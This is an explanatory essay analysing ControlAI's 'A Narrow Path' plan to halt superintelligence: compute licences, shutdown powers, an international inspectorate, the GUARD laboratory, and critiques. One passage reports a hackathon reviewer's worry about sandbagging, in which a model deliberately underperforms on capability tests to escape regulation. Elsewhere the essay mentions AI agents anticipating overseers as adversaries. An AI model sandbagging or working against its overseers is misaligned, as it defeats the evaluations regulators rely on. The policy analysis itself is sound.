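Limiting general intelligence requires a way to measure it, but Miotti and colleagues say that nobody can predict how intelligent an advanced AI will be. Miotti compares the situation to the study of heat before thermometers. People can tell that a mouse is more intelligent than a flower, but they have no scale for measuring a new model. The "scaling laws" that AI companies rely on show that more computing power gives a better model, but not at what point the model will be able to persuade people or write software as well as a professional.

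The plan therefore uses training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, judged this the most suitable metric then available for identifying general-purpose models that deserve oversight, partly because it correlates with capabilities and risks. American and European regulators already used compute thresholds to trigger duties such as reporting and testing, whereas *A Narrow Path* requires developers to get permission to cross its threshold.

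Miotti calls compute a very good proxy, but only a proxy, and the plan adds a second test. Evaluators would give an AI the same tasks as human remote workers, and if it did better than they did, the law would treat it as having crossed a compute threshold. This should catch a model that is unusually capable for its size. Miotti prefers this test to standard benchmarks, which developers quickly learn to beat and which mostly rank AIs against each other.

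An agent that succeeds at 79% of one kind of task and 25% of another, as in OpenAI's figures, may beat remote workers in some jobs and lose badly in others, so the result of such a test would depend on which tasks the evaluators choose. It is also unclear whether an AI that outperforms remote workers would be licensed or banned. It would need a licence under the test, but the brief bans AI that surpasses people "in general tasks", and remote work covers much of what most people would call general tasks. Miotti expects AI to automate the vast majority of labour even without superintelligence, so many systems could fall near the boundary between the two.

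### Licences, penalties and the regulator

ControlAI proposes three licences:

| Licence | Who needs it | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train | A detailed plan for managing risks, with shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second | Hardware tracking and identity checks on customers |
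| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Automatic approval unless the application significantly upgrades the model's capabilities |

A data centre running at the compute threshold of 10^17 operations a second would need 10^8 seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the 10^25 operations at which a model needs a licence. xAI's Memphis cluster could do it in about 28 hours if each of its 100,000 chips performed 10^15 operations a second without interruption. Miotti also wants to cap the total computing power of any one data centre, so that governments would know roughly how long they had to react if a developer decided to cheat. Nuclear inspectors calculate "breakout time" for the same reason.

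Neither threshold is high by current standards. The original GPT-4 was trained with about twice the compute the training limit allows, and about a hundred of xAI's chips would be enough to require a compute licence. The rules would cover many organisations that are far from building superintelligence.

The four prohibitions apply to models of any size. A developer that broke one could lose its licences, have its systems deleted by the regulator, and face criminal prosecution. The American brief leaves out deletion and prosecution. Both versions have a practical gap because the regulator would learn about large models from licence applications, but a developer working below the thresholds would have no reason to apply.

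ControlAI wants governments to turn their existing AI safety institutes into independent regulators. In the United States, it would have the regulator led by a panel of commissioners nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with staggered terms and near-equal numbers from the two parties. Fees from the companies it oversees could fund the agency, on the model of the Food and Drug Administration. The American brief also expands on the application licence. Developers would have to declare the purposes and sectors for which they planned to use a model, so that a company could not get a dangerous general-purpose model approved for one narrow job and then sell it for other uses.

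In June 2025 the research organisation Apart Research held a hackathon on the plan's weaknesses. One participant, Gideon Daniel Giftson T, reviewed all six Phase 0 policies, and the summary is preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*. Giftson found vague definitions, technically unsound rules on AI capabilities, an inequitable licensing framework and no planning for rare, extreme events. The reviewer singled out "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. That would be a serious problem for the comparison with remote workers, because a capable system could avoid the rules by working below its ability.

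The summary does not explain the charge of inequity, but *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* makes the related argument that licensing would concentrate the industry further, to the benefit of a few large technology companies. Fees and paperwork take up a larger share of a small firm's budget than of Google's. But concentration also helps the regulator, which can inspect five companies much more thoroughly than five hundred.

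The same essay argues that governments would need extraordinary powers to enforce licences unless every capable developer complied voluntarily. Docker raised a similar worry about authoritarian control. Miotti replied that people aren't allowed to build nuclear weapons in their backyards either, and that few people regard this as tyranny. The comparison works for giant data centres, which are expensive, conspicuous and few, but it works less well if dangerous AI becomes cheap.

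### Better algorithms

A commenter on LessWrong thought the plan's main weakness was that regulating and monitoring large data centres does not easily stop researchers from finding better algorithms. Miotti accepts that algorithms matter. Developers got much more from the same compute when they adopted the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which gave them a better way to balance model size against the amount of training data. Models such as o1 also improve their answers by using more compute after training, which a threshold on training compute does not count.

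If researchers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, the requirement would fall about a millionfold in 20 years. A model that takes 10^25 operations today would then take 10^19, which one of xAI's chips could perform in under three hours. Progress may well slow before then, but *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* concludes from the same trend that licences would gain a few years at most, far short of the plan's target.

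The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and having a way to update it. ControlAI's regulator would have an expert board that could change the thresholds. Changing them would work for some years, but in the example above the board would eventually have to license individual chips.

The ban on AIs improving AIs helps more, because it acts more directly than the rest of Phase 0 on the speed of algorithmic progress. If METR is right about where Anthropic's acceleration comes from, the effect would be large. This is a good reason to keep the condition that the other LessWrong commenter wanted to drop. The ban does not close the gap, though, since people may still improve algorithms by hand. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute tries to close it in its draft *An International Agreement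 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which relies mainly on controlling hardware but also restricts research. Restrictions on research would be much harder to defend than a rule about data centres, because they would limit what scientists may study.

A ban on new data centres would be a still blunter measure. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour reject such a ban in the United States because dangerous AI could still be built, and they call for a prohibition on superintelligence itself. This is consistent with Phase 0, where the compute limits support the prohibitions rather than replace them, but it requires regulators to recognise a forbidden system in time.

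### Who turns it off

*A Narrow Path* makes the AI developer or the company that supplies the computing power responsible for shutting down a dangerous system. A LessWrong commenter argued that either might be slow to act because a shutdown would be costly and painful for them. The commenter suggested giving the regulator the power to shut systems down and letting companies sue for damages if it did so needlessly.

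This objection is sound, because a shutdown is likely to matter most when the situation is uncertain, and a company can then tell itself that the alarm is false while seeing exactly what it would lose by stopping. ControlAI partly answers the objection in its later brief by allowing the regulator's board to order the shutdown of models and applications. The brief omits the right to damages, which would give the board a reason to be careful. Company staff would still have to carry out the order, unless the chips could check for a valid licence and stop working without one. The commenter came to think Miotti and colleagues saw the company-run switch as a stopgap until such hardware was in wide use.

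In June 2026 the American government showed that it can act against a model without the developer's consent. It applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress describes the result as an emerging system of de facto licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. But Anthropic had already trained both models, and a training licence would have applied before training began. A developer can also keep running a model after withdrawing it from the public, which a shutdown order would prohibit.

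## Phases 1 and 2 of A Narrow Path: international institutions and controlled AI

Under Phase 0, each country would restrain its own AI companies by law. Miotti told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that such laws would not survive on their own. A government that restrains its companies while rivals keep developing AI will start to question the rules, then weaken them or stop enforcing them. A technical breakthrough in controlling AI would not remove the problem, because the company that made it could not stop a company abroad from releasing an AI that nobody controls.

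Phase 1 aims to remove this pressure with a treaty. It starts from non-proliferation, the principle in nuclear arms control that as few parties as possible should hold the most dangerous technology. Each new holder increases the risk of accident or misuse and gives everyone else another reason to drop their safeguards. Miotti would also apply the principle to "open weights", barring developers from publishing sufficiently powerful models for anyone to download.

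*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews treaty proposals made since 2023 and gives two more reasons to act internationally. The supply chain for AI chips is global, so checking compliance will probably require several countries, and the harms would cross borders.

The strength of the pressure would depend on what governments believe. If all of them were sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own citizens, none would expect to gain by building it. But they don't all believe this, and an AI just short of superintelligence would be very valuable to an economy or an army. A government could accept the whole argument of *The Compendium* and still want to get as close to superintelligence as possible.

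### Inspectors

The treaty would create an International AI Safety Commission modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The commission would track stocks of AI chips, check that every member had a licensing system and was enforcing the Phase 0 conditions, and help members monitor each other. Miotti expects a group of countries to start the system and then bring in others through benefits and sanctions.

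This scheme would monitor computing power much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium. Advanced chips are expensive physical objects, and their supply depends on a few companies, chiefly ASML, TSMC and Nvidia. A large data centre uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. Inspectors could begin by visiting in person. Later, they could use the chips to verify that a training run had permission, that the developer's licence was still valid, and how much computing power the run had used. Yoshua Bengio and others were already working on such chips in 2024. Miotti thought the chips would reveal far more than inspectors can see of nuclear programmes, but he did not want governments to wait for them, because any method of verification depends on a political agreement.

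The comparison with uranium no longer holds once training ends, because uranium stays scarce, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost. The commission would therefore have to catch a forbidden model before or during training. Miotti also pointed out that, unlike a bomb, an AI agent acts on its own and can anticipate its overseers as an enemy would.

Docker raised the common objection that international law lacks strong enforcement, and asked how the United States and China would ever agree. Miotti answered with precedents. The IAEA works fairly well, countries have rarely used biological weapons since a convention banned them, and the major powers gave up human cloning although it might have been valuable to them.

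The record is more mixed than that. North Korea expelled IAEA inspectors in 2002 and tested a nuclear bomb four years later. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret bioweapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectorate. The world survived these failures, but in Miotti's view it would not survive a single superintelligence.

Miotti also argued that the alternative to cooperation is war. If countries do not agree to hold back, one will eventually have to force the others to stop, and some of the others have nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to try for a treaty first, but it doesn't make the treaty more likely to last.

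### GUARD

Fear may not persuade a country to join the treaty if it has little prospect of building superintelligence itself. Docker suggested that Nigeria's economy, for example, might grow faster outside the treaty. To give such countries a reason to join, A Narrow Path proposes the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD), a joint laboratory modelled on CERN, the physics centre near Geneva that many countries fund together. GUARD would do riskier and more advanced research than private companies could, under the security that governments use for national secrets. Once it had shown a system to be safe, it would share the system with member states, which could use it for scientific problems or to automate some kinds of work. GUARD would also give governments that might otherwise race each other a legal project to fund.

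Docker doubted that Nigeria would receive much, since most advances could be used for both good and bad purposes. Miotti accepted the point about misuse. A stronger version of AlphaFold could help somebody design a new pathogen, even though it would not escape human control. GUARD might therefore share some results with member governments but not the public. This makes membership less attractive, because Nigeria would give up its freedom to build in return for benefits that GUARD's managers could withhold on safety grounds.

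It would also be hard to show that a general system was safe. Scholefield and colleagues note that researchers still regard safety testing as an immature science and that Britain's AI institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a predecessor to GUARD that would be the only facility in the world allowed to develop advanced AI models. One critic, discussing Miotti's earlier treaty work online, called exempting such a laboratory from limits on computing power a very bad idea. The limits are needed because nobody knows how to build AGI safely, and this is as true of an international laboratory as of OpenAI. If a limit is low enough to cross safely, countries will want to cross it for their own critical projects, but if it is high enough that crossing it might be dangerous, the laboratory shouldn't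 cross it either.

A partial answer is that some systems are dangerous mainly because someone might steal or misuse them, and a guarded laboratory can handle those systems better than a company can. Miotti also intends GUARD to stay short of superintelligence. But its staff would need to know where superintelligence begins, and the science they could use to determine this belongs to Phase 2.

A LessWrong commenter saw the plan as a variant of a Manhattan Project for intelligence, with a ban on competitors, and suggested that GUARD raise money as companies do, by selling shares and subscriptions to its models. The commenter thought this might make the AI industry more willing to accept the plan, and would shorten the dangerous period by making GUARD more productive. Selling shares could win over investors who would otherwise lose the most valuable research to a public body. But GUARD is supposed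 to hold systems back until it has shown them to be safe, and shareholders would press it to release them early, putting it under the same commercial pressure as the companies it replaced.

### A science of intelligence

The goal of Phase 2 is "transformative" AI, which could automate most work but would remain a tool under human control. Miotti's first requirement is a mature science of intelligence, including a way to measure intelligence. Engineers could then find how intelligent an AI would have to be to overpower people, and keep their systems below that level by a safety margin.

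Docker was sceptical, because inventors usually build first and explain later. People ran steam engines, watched them fail and improved them before anyone had a grand theory. Miotti replied that people can learn from one exploded factory or one crashed plane, but might get no second try with superintelligence. The physicists who built the first atomic bomb could at least calculate whether it would set fire to the atmosphere, because they had a theory. AI developers have nothing comparable. (Even a good theory leaves room for surprises. The American Castle Bravo test of 1954 exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, so the safety margin would have to be wide.)

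Miotti would start with crude measures, such as Phase 0's comparison with remote workers, without waiting for a complete theory. But if an AI can be excellent at one research task and poor at the next, as OpenAI's agents are, a single number will not show where the danger begins.

The plan also calls for AI that is safe by design. Developers would specify exactly what a system must and must not do, then prove that it complies, as engineers have done for some helicopter and nuclear software. Miotti would start with the core components and accept proofs that rest on assumptions, such as that the system has limited computing power and no internet connection. Narrow AI could help find the proofs, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaProof does in mathematics. AlphaProof is a found system, so a regulator would have to decide whether using such a system to make another AI safer breaks the ban on AIs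 improving AIs.

Since that interview, AI has become far better at writing proofs about ordinary software. Specifying what to prove is harder. An engineer can define a memory error exactly, but nobody has a mathematical definition of harming people that covers every situation a general-purpose AI might meet.

Even if all this worked, Miotti expects large political problems to remain. People would have to decide which jobs, such as politics, to keep for humans and how to divide the wealth. Whoever controlled the technology would have enormous economic and military power. In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, David Wood (writing as dw2, 2025) thinks this danger deserves as much attention as misaligned AI. He wants safeguards in place well before machines do almost every job better than humans, because most people will then have no economic value to bargain with and will depend on the machines'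 owners.

Miotti presents GUARD as the safeguard because it would commit its members to sharing the benefits. But the people who receive those benefits may have no say in how GUARD is run. A body that could automate most of the world's work would need strong checks on its managers.

### The charge of authoritarian control

Docker's worry about authoritarian control applies most to Phase 1, where an international institution would decide what everyone may build. Some people might prefer to risk superintelligence. Miotti admitted there is a trade-off, and extended the comparison with nuclear weapons to biological ones, since people are glad that nobody may build either at home.

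Miotti's better argument is that spreading dangerous AI leads to more surveillance. If every house contained something as destructive as a nuclear weapon, governments would have to watch every house. They could leave everybody else alone if they controlled a small number of data centres now.

But if better algorithms make small machines dangerous too, the plan will only have postponed the surveillance that Miotti wants to avoid. The nuclear comparison also leaves out GUARD, the single institution where the plan would put the most capable AI. Nuclear treaties left the weapons with several rival states, which can check one another.

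### The plan in China

Another participant in the Apart Research hackathon used a LessWrong post to test the plan against China's political system, and found four doubtful assumptions.

The first is that national regulators will be independent of politics. *A Narrow Path* would let them dissolve a company and auction its assets in extreme cases. The post's author argues that in China, central government, local government and business can all pressure a regulator, citing the attempt to regulate the power industry independently in the early 2000s and the cancelled stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group in 2020. The author proposes asking for competence and transparency instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already works this way. Its regulators sit inside Party-led ministries, and IAEA inspectors work alongside them.

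The Ant Group case also supports the plan. Chinese authorities stopped what would have been the largest stock market listing in history two days before it was due, so they can restrain a powerful company when they want to. A regulator that obeys the Party could enforce a halt if the Party wanted one.

The second assumption is that local governments will carry out national policy. Local leaders win promotion through growth and investment, and an AI company may bring both. During the clean-air campaign of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions, switching off monitors and delaying enforcement, until Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them. The author recommends stronger outside checks. An international body could also offer equipment and training as a diplomatic way to get observers into the provinces. More direct Party involvement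 might help too, although the author is unsure because it conflicts with the usual principles of independent regulation.

The third assumption is that AI companies will comply. The author cites a software scandal at the retailer Pinduoduo as a sign of weak internal oversight and suggests better technical checks, backed by the Party committees that already exist in many firms.

The fourth assumption is that China will still want the treaty in later years. China has a lot to lose by leaving while it depends on foreign chips, but it will have less to lose as its own chips and models improve. The author says the United States is already in that position. Either country might quietly back a laboratory that skirts the rules. The other would then do the same, and the race would resume. *A Narrow Path* doesn't address states that break away until Phase 1, which the author thinks is too late. In the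 author's view, the first agreement should include trade sanctions for leaving and rewards for staying, such as access to chips, senior roles in GUARD and a promised share of the profits from any safe AGI.

This fourth problem matters most, because a government that wants the treaty can deal with its own provinces and companies, but inspectors can't make up for a government that doesn't want it. It is also the least specific to China. The author thinks the United States and its leading AI companies may be the larger obstacle at present, and warns that treating China as unable to comply could ruin negotiations before they start.

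### Later plans

The 20-year halt in *A Narrow Path* would run to 2044 if counted from 2024. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, or about fourteen years. MIRI's treaty draft of November 2025 has no end date and would postpone superintelligence until people had developed adequate safeguards, potentially for decades. A fixed date is easier for governments to agree to, but each of them would then know when to be ready to race. An open-ended halt avoids this, but somebody has to judge when the safeguards are good enough, and they would be guessing without something like the Phase 2 science.

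MIRI's draft also needs a weaker premise. Its drafters believe that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone, but they ask what governments should do if the chance were only 10%, a figure they say many experts accept. A reader unconvinced by the last steps of *The Compendium* could still support a treaty because of a 10% risk. The drafters acknowledge that their agreement would mean giving up some useful AI, ending the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to foreign inspectors. They also accept that it would create some openings for authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more.

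ControlAI would require a training licence only from 10^25 operations, a looser threshold than those its own team had proposed before. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Wasil wanted international rules to begin at 10^21 operations, which one of xAI's chips could perform in under twelve days, and a multinational laboratory to take over at 10^24. Tolga Bilge, another of the four people who wrote *A Narrow Path*, had proposed a joint laboratory for everything above 10^23 and a complete ban above 2.5 × 10^25. A lower limit stays effective for longer as algorithms improve, but one at 10^21 would also cover a good deal of ordinary university research.

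Scholefield and colleagues propose a milder form of enforcement. A network of national AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold, along with their developers' security and management, and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Countries that already have such institutes could start quickly. But development would continue until an audit found a problem, so the treaty would depend heavily on tests that Scholefield and colleagues call immature.

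In an earlier dw2 post, from November 2024, Wood suggested an adaptable treaty. It would begin with specific prohibitions, and he thought the Phase 0 list was as good a starting point as any. Members would halt all major improvements in AI if the science of intelligence went badly, but could allow a single global body to build superintelligence if it went well. Wood considered China and the United States essential members from the start.

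### What governments have agreed

Governments have begun to talk about human control of AI, but they are a long way from Phase 1. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

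Burnham warns of the danger that the ban on AIs improving AIs is meant to prevent, but the compact's stated aims do not include a ban. Independent checks could become a small part of what the International AI Safety Commission would do. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, Business Quarter (2026) reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. ControlAI's campaign assumes the opposite order, in which national laws build pressure for a treaty.

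The United States and China have also started to talk. After a summit in September, Washington announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account referred to keeping AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke (2026) wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

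The Institute for Progress wants the US government to use the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Engineers from both countries could begin that work before their governments accept any limits, and a future inspectorate would need it to operate.
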